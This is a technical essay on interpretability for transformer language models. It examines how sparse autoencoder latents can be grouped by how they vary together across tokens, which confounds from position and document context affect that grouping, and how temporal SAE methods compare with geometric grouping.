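# Confounds in grouping transformer features by how they vary together across token positions

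## How features can be grouped by the way they vary along a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. The list at a given layer is the token's *activation*. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) adds its output. Single entries of the list rarely mean anything, so interpretability researchers look for *features*, which are properties of the text, such as "this is French" or "this is a weekday", that the model represents as directions or small subspaces of activation space.

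The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. For the activation $x_t$ at token position $t$ it computes a set of non-negative numbers $f_{j,t}$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x}_t = b + \sum_j f_{j,t}\, d_j$$

Each $j$ indexes a *latent* with decoder direction $d_j$ and activation $f_{j,t}$ on token $t$. Training keeps the reconstruction error low and the number of non-zero activations small. The dictionaries are large. For example, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 20 of which were active on an average token.

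Such a dictionary is a flat list, but some of its entries belong together. One proposed way to find them is to group latents that rise and fall together along a text, or that persist together. However, two latents can do this for reasons unrelated to a common concept, for instance because both are often active in legal documents.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The days of the week are the standard example of a concept that needs more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, so identifying a day takes two coordinates. The models that can do weekday arithmetic also use the circle. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as "two days from Monday". When the researchers changed its position on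 the circle in early layers and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer moved almost as much as when they swapped in the whole activation from another prompt.

Anyone can put two unrelated features side by side and call the pair two-dimensional, so the definition has to exclude that. Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function from some inputs, those on which it is active, to vectors with $d_f$ entries. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits the vector into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet at least one of two conditions:

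- The distribution is *separable*: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are their illustration.
- The distribution is a *mixture* of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions: $p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b)$, where $\delta(b)$ pins $b$ to zero. A code with one direction for each breed of dog would be a mixture.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either, and a *subspace feature* is an irreducible feature with two or more dimensions. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues defined graded versions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fits into a thin band around a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane). On a score combining the two indices, the circles for days, months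 and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents. But the definitions are purely statistical, so a high score does not establish that the model computes with the feature.

Recent evidence has made it less certain that the weekday circle is really a circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around it at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model's behaviour changed in steps, little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the representation consists of seven discrete states that happen to lie in a ring. This matters a little for the definition, because a line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the points, so seven tight clusters are closer to a mixture than a filled ring would be. However, the states still lie in a plane, and identifying the day still takes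 two coordinates.

An SAE tends to split the weekday plane among many latents that point to different places on the circle. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active on most weekday tokens, which the sparsity penalty discourages. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents spans the subspace and is active for every value of the concept. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap. In *dilution*, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no compact set accounts for the whole curve. The paper's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstruction of a concept kept improving well past the point where the number of latents equalled the concept's number of dimensions. Recovering the weekday plane therefore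 requires picking its latents out of tens of thousands, either by comparing their decoder directions or by comparing their behaviour across tokens.

### Statistics of joint variation

The simplest comparison looks only at whether latents are on or off. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active and $p_{ij}$ the share on which $i$ and $j$ are both active (their *co-activation*). The phi coefficient is

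$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation of two on/off signals. It equals 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that are always active together, so it works well for a captured subspace. Shattered subspaces are harder to detect. Two latents that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and never on the same one, have $\phi = -p/(1-p)$. If each is active on one token in a thousand, $\phi$ is about $-0.001$, which is too close to 0 to notice. If we count only day-of-the-week tokens, and each of seven latents is active on a different day, $\phi$ for the same pair is $-1/6$. The choice of tokens therefore matters as much as the formula. Bhalla and colleagues warn of a more basic problem, which is that raw co-activation doesn't distinguish latents that jointly represent one structure from concepts that merely tend to appear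 together.

*Plain correlation* also takes account of size. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the strength of a signal on token $t$, either a latent's activation or the projection of $x_t$ onto some direction. Then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_j)}}$$

The correlation $r$ cannot detect the dependence between the two coordinates of a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on the circle and equally frequent, the product of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ averages to zero, so $r = 0$ even though no rotation can make the two signals independent.

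*Energy correlation*, the correlation of $y_i^2$ with $y_j^2$, fixes this by squaring the coordinates first. Suppose the weekday plane is active on a share $q$ of all tokens and both coordinates are zero elsewhere. The energy correlation is then $(1-2q)/(3-2q)$, which is about 1/3 for a rare concept. For a concept that is always active, it is $-1$, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ and one square can grow only if the other shrinks. The positive value therefore comes entirely from the shared switch, meaning that both coordinates are zero on the same tokens. Two independent Gaussian coordinates behind one switch are separable and so reducible, but their energy correlation is $(1-q)/(3-q)$, which is also about 1/3 when $q$ is small. A researcher who measures 1/3 cannot tell from that number which kind of pair it is.

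The statistics $\phi$, plain correlation and energy correlation do not depend on token order. Shuffling the tokens of a text, while keeping each token's signals together, leaves all three unchanged. Persistence and slowness do depend on order.

For *lagged persistence*, Luo and colleagues project the activation onto a latent's unit-length decoder direction, $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot x_t$, and ask how much of the rise at the moment of activity is left $\tau$ tokens later:

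$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_{j,t} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_{j,t} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

$R_j$ is 1 when the whole rise remains and 0 when the projection has fallen back to its average. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses a cruder measure, the run length, which is the number of consecutive tokens on which a latent stays active. A latent can have a run length of one and a slowly falling $R_j$, because it may be active on a single token but leave a trace along its direction for many more.

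*Slowness* is the mean squared change from one token to the next, for a signal with mean zero and unit variance:

$$\Delta(y) = \big\langle (y_t - y_{t-1})^2 \big\rangle, \qquad \langle y\rangle = 0,\quad \langle y^2\rangle = 1$$

Without the unit-variance condition, shrinking any signal would make it count as slower. If the statistics of $y$ do not change along the text, multiplying out the square gives $\Delta = 2 - 2\rho(1)$, where $\rho(1)$ is the correlation between the signal and its value one token earlier. $\Delta$ is 2 for a signal that earlier tokens do not help to predict, and close to 0 for one that stays constant through each document.

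Persistence and slowness each describe one signal, so neither is enough to group latents. A researcher can group latents with similar curves, or search for groups $G$ whose pooled energy $\sum_{i \in G} y_i^2$ has a small $\Delta$.

Order-based statistics also depend on more than token order. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of whole activations, which is the average dot product of two activations $\tau$ tokens apart, and then shuffled the token positions within each sequence. The autocorrelation fell to a nonzero floor that depends only on the mean activation of each sequence. Anything constant through a document contributes to that floor at every lag.

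### The idea inherited from vision research

The search for groups with slowly changing energy comes from models of the visual cortex. An object in a film usually stays in view for many frames while its position, angle and lighting change. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, built a probabilistic model with a binary variable for the presence of each visual element and several continuous variables for its current appearance, and fitted it to film from a camera on a cat's head. When they showed the fitted model a drifting stripe pattern, the presence variable rose to nearly one and stayed there while the appearance variables oscillated. For example, if two coordinates follow $a\cos\omega t$ and $a\sin\omega t$, each changes at every frame, but their energy, the sum of their squares, stays at $a^2$ for as long as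 the object is in view. A group can therefore be identified by coordinates that change quickly while their combined energy changes slowly.

Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells*, used slowness as a training objective. Each unit's output was the square root of the summed squared outputs of four filters, and training made it change as slowly as possible relative to its variance. The filters within a unit came to share an orientation but differ in position. This pattern disappeared when frames were paired randomly, so the grouping came from time order. The filters also depend on the training criterion. Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, trained the same network on natural films, once to make the units' energies change slowly and once to make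 them sparse, and got very different filters. Sparseness favoured localised filters, and slowness worked against them.

### Where text differs from film

Neighbouring tokens mostly do not resemble each other the way neighbouring frames of a film do. In the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", the weekday occupies one token. The next weekday may come forty tokens later and may be any of the seven, without the text passing through the days in between. Gupta and colleagues looked for activations in the gaps between weekdays on the ring, using nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, and found that natural text does not systematically fill those gaps.

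This is a serious problem for the slow-energy criterion. Suppose the weekday plane is active only on isolated tokens, which make up a share $q$ of the total. Each coordinate then has $\Delta = 2$, the value for an unpredictable signal, and the pooled energy has $\Delta = 2/(1-q)$, which is slightly worse. The criterion would not identify the weekday plane as slow, even though it is the best-known subspace feature.

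An activation also holds information about earlier tokens, which attention copies forward. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the 500 preceding activations span up to 80% of the variance of the current one, though any 500 vectors would span some of it by chance. They also showed that the standard SAE objective amounts to assuming that latents are independent from one token to the next, which the data plainly contradict. Luo and colleagues observed that after a latent has been active, activations stay raised along its direction for spans that differ widely between latents. When they let an SAE learn a timescale for each latent, most were fast and a small tail was slow. Text therefore contains slow signals, but it is much less clear whether these are the signals that mark the coordinates of a single concept.

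### Splitting an activation into means and a remainder

A simple piece of bookkeeping makes the alternatives precise. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, take the activations $h_{c,t}$ of many sequences $c$ of equal length $T$ and write each as a sum of four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

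Here $\mu$ is the global mean over all $C$ sequences and all positions. The position mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over sequences at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over the positions of sequence $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance with position and sequence as factors. Song and Zhong found that the context means cluster by document and topic, and that the position means trace a smooth curve. They also found that this curve makes up a large part of the activation in GPT-2 and a much smaller part in Llama 2.

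Each set of means sums to zero, and the residuals sum to zero along both rows and columns, so all the cross terms drop out of a covariance. For any two directions $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u\cdot h,\, v\cdot h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (u\cdot\mathrm{pos}_t)(v\cdot\mathrm{pos}_t) + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (u\cdot\mathrm{ctx}_c)(v\cdot\mathrm{ctx}_c) + \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} (u\cdot\mathrm{resid}_{c,t})(v\cdot\mathrm{resid}_{c,t})$$

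The plain covariance between any two directions is therefore exactly the sum of a position part, a context part and a residual part. Squaring mixes these parts, so for energies one has to decompose the squared signal itself. Likewise, for on/off signals one has to decompose the binary signal.

Context can matter a lot even inside a genuine subspace feature such as the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the preceding text shifts all seven days together. The scatter of activations for the same day had a radius 0.65 times that of the ring. Subtracting the mean of the seven variants from each context reduced this to 0.23, so in squared terms about seven eighths of the scatter was an offset common to all seven days. (They averaged over variants of one token, not over positions, but the logic is the same.) The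 residual can also have temporal structure of its own. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the mean of each sequence, the remaining autocorrelation still tracked the persistence of latents from layer to layer, in most cases more closely than before.

Two latents may vary together because of any of the three parts. They could share a position part because both are strong near the start of a sequence, and a context part because both belong to one topic, language or format. The coordinates of one concept would move together from token to token in the residual, but the residual also includes changes of topic within a document and extreme values on a few special tokens. Any method that groups features by co-variation has to determine which of these parts produced the value it measured.

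## The case for using variation across tokens

There is still a good argument for studying how latents vary along a text. Some properties of a text persist while others change. A paragraph may stay on plant biology for a hundred tokens while its nouns, verbs and punctuation change from one token to the next. If a language model represents the persistent properties, the corresponding patterns in its activations should persist too. A researcher who ignores token order then discards evidence about which patterns correspond to which property.

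### What token order adds

Artificial text is the best place to check this because the researcher knows the hidden variables. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on sequences of 32 tokens generated from a binary tree. Each hidden symbol expands by fixed rules into two symbols on the level below, and the symbols on the bottom level are the tokens. A symbol one level up therefore spans two tokens, a symbol two levels up spans four, and so on. The autocorrelation of the layer 4 activations fell in steps at the lags where these spans end. The persistent encoding of the hidden symbols accounted for 55 to 95% of this autocorrelation. The steps appeared one by one during training, each when the model learned the corresponding level of the tree.

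The evidence from real text is weaker because nobody knows the hidden variables. In five language models, Cagnetta and Acevedo took long runs of tokens on which a latent stayed active and removed that latent's decoder direction from the activations. The autocorrelation within the run fell by 3 to 13%, depending on the model and the corpus. When they instead removed a latent that was active at the start of the run but did not persist, the autocorrelation fell by less than 1%. However, the autocorrelation is a dot product and they did not rerun the model, so the experiment measures how much of that product lies along one direction and doesn't test whether the model uses the persistence.

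There is also a theoretical reason to want token order. Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussian signals with unit variance, whose correlations with their own values one token earlier are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. A researcher sees only a rotated version of them:

$$y_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta, \qquad y_2 = -s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta$$

On any single token $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent whatever $\theta$ is, so same-token data cannot reveal the original directions. Across tokens,

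$$\mathbb{E}[y_{1,t}\,y_{2,t-1}] = (\rho_2-\rho_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

If $\rho_1 \neq \rho_2$, this is zero only when the axes line up with the original signals, so the difference in timescale identifies them. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) pursues a more general version of this idea. In its model of activations, each latent depends on other latents at the same token and on latents at earlier tokens. The aim is to guarantee that the data determine the latents.

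If two signals have the same autocorrelation at every lag, the lagged covariance is zero at every angle, so token order cannot separate them. This is a problem for grouping features, because the signals come out as one two-dimensional block even if they are unrelated.

### Why standard SAEs make no use of it

The independence assumption that Lubana and colleagues found in standard SAEs follows from the form of the training objective. Write $f_t$ for the list of latent activations on token $t$. An SAE minimises

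$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(f_t)\Big)$$

where $R$ is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the activations or the number of non-zero ones. In Bayesian terms, minimising this sum means finding the most probable latents given the data. The reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood (up to constants), and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

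$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

This is the definition of independent draws from one distribution. Some SAEs have a fixed number $K$ of active latents per token in place of a penalty, and a sum of terms $(\lVert f_t\rVert_0-K)^2$, one for each token, expresses that constraint, so the argument goes through. (It is slightly looser for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number of active latents over a batch. There a token with many active latents leaves fewer for the others, until one replaces the hard limit by a penalty.)

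If $R$ is the sum of the activations, the prior is also a product over latents within each token. Under this prior, any two latents are therefore independent, whether they are on the same token or on neighbouring ones.

A prior is only a starting assumption, and enough data can outweigh it. The latents of ordinary SAEs do persist across tokens, as Luo and colleagues found, and their past activations help to reconstruct later tokens. Training does not reward temporal structure, but this result does not imply that the trained latents lack it.

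A second proposition from Lubana and colleagues is more relevant to grouping. Suppose that activations near some point can vary in more than $K$ independent directions, but the SAE may use only $K$ latents per token. With a fixed set of $K$ latents, the reconstructions stay in a flat region of at most $K$ dimensions, so they cannot match the activations' variation in every direction. If the reconstruction error is still low, the set of active latents must change between neighbouring points, so two activations with almost the same content can have different active latents.

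Plain co-activation has trouble detecting a shattered subspace, which is the best argument for using timing instead. If the underlying variable changes gradually, the latents activate one after another within a short stretch of text, and activity in one predicts activity in the next a few tokens later. The argument therefore doesn't apply to variables such as the weekday, which does not change gradually in ordinary prose.

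### How much of an activation its context accounts for

To measure how far real activations depart from independence, Lubana and colleagues took many sequences, subtracted the average activation at the target position, and projected each activation $x_t$ onto the space spanned by the $w$ activations before it. With $c_{t,w}$ for the projection and $d$ running over its entries, the share of variance explained is

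$$\frac{\sum_d \mathrm{Var}(c_{t,w,d})}{\sum_d \mathrm{Var}(x_{t,d})}$$

This is the share that reached 80% with 500 tokens of context.

Activations in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models Lubana and colleagues analysed, have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance by chance. Activations from unrelated texts would capture more, because all texts use some directions much more heavily than others. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their curve, but they don't quantify the gap. The projection's coefficients are also fitted to $x_t$ itself, so it measures how much of $x_t$ the context could express, which is more than the context predicts. Anything constant through a document is present in both $x_t$ and its context, so it also counts towards the 80%.

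They also compared real activations with *surrogate data*, which they built to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistics do not depend on token position. They used two surrogates:

- For the number of directions in use, they shuffled the token positions within each sequence. The measure was $1/\mathrm{tr}(C_t^2)$, where $C_t$ is the average of $x_t x_t^\top$ over sequences after scaling each activation to unit length. It equals $k$ when the energy is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In real activations it rose steadily with position, and in the shuffled ones it stayed nearly flat.
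- For autocorrelation, they took the table of similarities between all pairs of positions and replaced every entry by the average for its lag. The surrogate therefore depends on lag alone. The real similarities at a given lag also changed with position.

Activations become richer as a text goes on, and the dependence between tokens varies with position. This contradicts the SAE prior that sparsity is the same at every position. It is also a problem for order-based statistics such as slowness and lagged persistence, which are usually averaged over all positions. Neither surrogate removes the document-level signal, so the comparison does not show how much of the dependence comes from topic or language.

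### Temporal SAEs

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective so that it depends on token order. They start from a model of how people produce language, in which an activation is a function $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$ of high-level variables $h_t$, such as subject matter and intent, and low-level variables $l_t$, such as the grammatical gender of the current word. They assume that the high-level variables are nearly the same for any two tokens of a sequence, $h_t \approx h_{t'}$, and that these variables alone are enough to reconstruct the activation roughly, with the low-level variables supplying the rest.

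The design follows from these assumptions:

1. They divide about 16,000 latents into a high-level group with 20% of them and a low-level group with 80%.
2. The high-level group must reconstruct the activation by itself, and the two groups together must reconstruct it better. The loss is the sum of both errors.
3. A contrastive loss acts on the high-level group only. Training data come as pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that a batch mixes many texts.

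Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations for the later token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ those for the earlier token, and $s$ the cosine similarity. With $N$ pairs in a batch, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The previous token of the same text is the positive example and the previous tokens of the other pairs are the negatives. Without negatives, the high-level latents could satisfy the loss by never changing at all, in any text.

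For small similarities the loss is approximately a constant plus

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii}+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the later token of pair $i$ and the earlier token of pair $j$. The loss is therefore low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts. A signal that is constant within a document and different between documents is ideal for this purpose, whatever it means.

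Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The closest comparison is a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same 20:80 split and the same two-stage reconstruction but no contrastive loss. The smoothness score is a latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, divided by the distance the whole activation moves, and averaged over latents and texts. Lower scores mean smoother latents.

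| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

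The Temporal SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as the Matryoshka SAE, and the smoothness of the whole dictionary hardly differs, but the Temporal SAE has its smooth latents in one group and its jumpy ones in the other. This smoothness measure depends on the scale of a latent, but measures that compare fast with slow fluctuations show a difference in the same direction. The ratio of fast to slow power in the high-level group was lower for the Temporal SAE than for the Matryoshka SAE, at 3.85 against 7.94 in a wavelet analysis, though only 0.75 against 0.77 in a Fourier analysis.

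To find out what the latents encode, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the latents. They used multiple-choice exam questions and labeled each token with the question's subject ("semantics"), which question the token came from ("context") and the token's part of speech ("syntax"). Temporal SAEs did better than both baselines on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax, and the pattern held on Wikipedia and web text. In an ablation on Pythia-160M with probes that used five latents, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the squared change from token to token lowered accuracy by 0.07 on semantics and 0.10 on context, and raised it by 0.01 on syntax.

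This ablation is informative because the plain penalty also favors latents that change slowly across tokens. It may have failed partly because shrinking the activations reduces the penalty, whereas cosine similarity ignores their size. But the plain penalty also removes the contrast with other texts, and performance fell most on the label that only identifies which question a token belongs to. Taking the positive example from a random earlier token also changes the balance between the three labels. The two groups of latents do not match the linguistic distinction neatly. The high-level latents were better at semantics and context, but part-of-speech information was spread equally over both groups.

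The Temporal SAEs also did well at steering, in which a researcher raises a latent's activation while the model generates text. Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 features in Gemma-2-2B at nine strengths, and another language model graded each output from 0 to 3 on the presence of the concept and from 0 to 3 on coherence. The Temporal SAE gave the best trade-off between the two grades, ahead of their own Matryoshka SAE and the best one publicly available for that model. At high strengths, the Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat tokens. The comparison with the public SAE isn't quite even, because its features had narrower descriptions that were harder to satisfy. The Temporal SAE's advantage is also unsurprising, since its latents are trained to stay active and steering keeps them active.

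In another application, they compared the latents' average activity on replies that human raters had chosen and replies the raters had rejected. Latents for "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active on the rejected replies. They traced this to length, since rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. This is a useful finding about the dataset, and also a case of two latents moving together because of a third variable, length, that neither represents.

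Tests by other researchers gave less consistent results. Luo and colleagues, who retrained Temporal SAEs as a baseline for their own method, reproduced the smoothness values on Gemma-2-2B but got the opposite order on Pythia-160M, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. Their lagged persistence measure, $R_j(\tau)$, did not clearly separate the two groups in either model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) examined a Temporal SAE on a single text sample in GPT-OSS-20B. When tokens were clustered by their high-level latents, the text stayed in one cluster for 4.6 tokens on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for baselines that included an ordinary SAE. But the single most active latent changed at 63% of tokens, compared with 58% for the ordinary SAE. This is consistent with the loss, which compares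 whole lists of high-level activations, so a list can stay similar while its largest entry keeps changing.

Results from video give some support for using time order during training rather than smoothing afterwards. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a running average over frames raised the correlation of SAE latents between successive frames to 0.28 but lowered probe accuracy from 19.1% to 7.1%. Contrastive training reached a correlation of 0.30 with an accuracy of 20.2%, only slightly above the ordinary SAE's. So training with a temporal objective can produce a different dictionary, not just a blurred version of the old one.

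### A predictable part and a novel part

Lubana and colleagues took another route, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. (Lubana and colleagues use the name "Temporal SAE" for it in the conference version, but it is a different method from the contrastive one.) They split the activation itself:

$$x_t \approx x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

An attention layer produces the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ by taking a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with the current activation determining the weights. An ordinary SAE then finds the novel part $x_{n,t}$ in the remainder. Only the novel part has to be sparse, so the independence assumption now applies only to the remainder. The paper acknowledges that this is still an assumption.

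On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part had 80.5% of the norm (the length of the vectors) but explained only 17% of the variance when used alone, while the novel part had 19.5% of the norm and explained 66%. Results were similar on stories and computer code, where the predictable part explained 11% and 14% of the variance.

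Lubana and colleagues infer that the predictable part carries a slow contextual signal, which dominates the average reconstruction, while the novel part carries the changes from token to token, which dominate the variance. They note that the predictable part's 80% share of the norm matches the 80% of variance that 500 tokens of context can span. The match is probably a coincidence, because norm and variance are different quantities. If a fluctuating vector of length 1 is added to a fixed vector of length 4, the fixed vector has 80% of the summed length but explains none of the variance. Every activation contains the global mean $\mu$, which is perfectly predictable and carries no information about the text. The paper's equations have no separate term for the mean, so it may account for much of the predictable part's 80%.

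The boundary between the parts also depends on training. The predictable part explained 40% of the variance on web text when trained without the novel part, more than twice its share when the two were trained together. During joint training, the two parts compete for the same signal, and in some runs the novel part suddenly became dominant. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part never came to dominate the norm.

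The division by speed is still convincing. They used a Fourier transform to split the activations from stories into a slow half and a fast half of equal energy, then compared each half with the latents using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they match fast signals more closely but also capture slow ones.

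Some of the slow content is clearly meaningful. In 50 synthetic stories with abrupt changes of scene, the predictable part was similar for tokens in the same event and dissimilar across events, even after subtracting the mean. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAE latents followed the misleading one. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, but it also arranged tokens smoothly from early to late in the conversation. Speaker role and token position both change slowly, and neither needs to share a concept with the other slow signals.

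### From shared timing to a shared subspace

Both methods sort features by timescale. Neither compares the decoder directions of latents in the same group or tests whether their joint distribution splits into independent parts, a test the definition of a subspace feature requires. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes Temporal SAEs in suitably narrow terms. It says that the loss favours latents that vary smoothly, and it attributes the link between smoothness and semantic content to Bhalla and colleagues.

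A latent for French and a latent for legal text can both stay constant through every document. They then have the same timescale, so both fall in the slow group. If the share of legal texts is the same in French as in other languages, the two latents are also independent and so form a reducible pair. Showing that two slow latents represent one concept therefore takes further evidence about their directions.

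The sorting itself shows one sign of geometric structure. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part of their codes mostly used about 2,000 dictionary entries and the novel part about 8,000 others. Within a sequence, the predictable codes had an effective rank of 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel ones. Slow signals therefore occupy few dimensions. But weighted averages over the same past tokens change little from one position to the next, so they would span few dimensions whether or not they belonged to a single concept.

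The closest evidence to a demonstration comes from artificial text. Lubana and colleagues assigned nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", to the points of a 3 × 3 grid. They then wrote out a random walk on the grid as a string of about 500 tokens, with each word a neighbour of the one before. Only the order of the words reveals the grid. Given enough of the walk, Gemma-2-2B began to predict words that fit the grid, and a two-dimensional projection of the predictable part showed the grid's layout clearly. Ordinary SAE latents and the novel part showed it only partially. The researchers then replaced the final token's position in this projection with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions shifted to that word's neighbours, and two of those four also responded to the same intervention on the novel part.

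Here timing did create a shared subspace, and the model used it at least some of the time. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and chose the pair of principal components that best displayed the grid. The text was also unusually favourable, because consecutive steps in a random walk are always next to each other on the grid.

No study of natural text seems to have grouped latents by slowness or persistence and then tested whether each group spans an irreducible subspace. Bhalla and colleagues come closest in their work on concept manifolds, but they recover groups from couplings fitted to latents' activity on the same token, without using time order. Luo and colleagues report topic groups whose latents stay active together, but this shared timing doesn't establish whether each group spans an irreducible subspace.

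A persistence score can also miss a variable that does persist. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not write a variable along the same direction at every position. If the direction changes as the text goes on, the projection onto any fixed direction fades even though the variable persists. Their autocorrelation is the trace of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[x_{t-\tau}\,x_t^{\top}]$ for centred activations. The full matrix also records how a signal along one direction predicts a later signal along another. They propose comparing the trace with the full matrix to find out how much of the persistence lies along fixed directions.

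## The case for grouping by geometry instead of timing

How often two latents are active together depends on the text that a researcher runs the model on. The latents for French and for legal language are active together almost all the time in a corpus of French court rulings, but almost never in a corpus of French novels and English contracts. The model and the two decoder directions are the same in both cases. If a subspace feature is a part of activation space in which the model stores one concept, then whether two latents belong to it depends on their decoder directions and should not change with the mix of documents.

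Directions also limit what the rest of the network can do with a latent. Later attention heads and feed-forward layers read the residual stream through matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices and two latents have unit-length directions with cosine similarity $c$, then

$$\lVert W d_i - W d_j\rVert \le \lVert W\rVert\sqrt{2-2c}$$

Latents with nearly the same direction therefore have nearly the same effect on $W$'s output, even if they are never active on the same token. Latents that are always active together may contribute to quite different computations if their directions are unrelated.

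Engels and colleagues formalize this view as the hypothesis $x_t = \sum_i V_i f_i(t)$. Under this hypothesis, only a few of the features $f_i$ are active on each token, each feature is irreducible, and the matrices $V_i$, which place the features in activation space, are nearly orthogonal. Grouping latents then means finding which $V_i$ each decoder direction belongs to.

### Latents that point the same way

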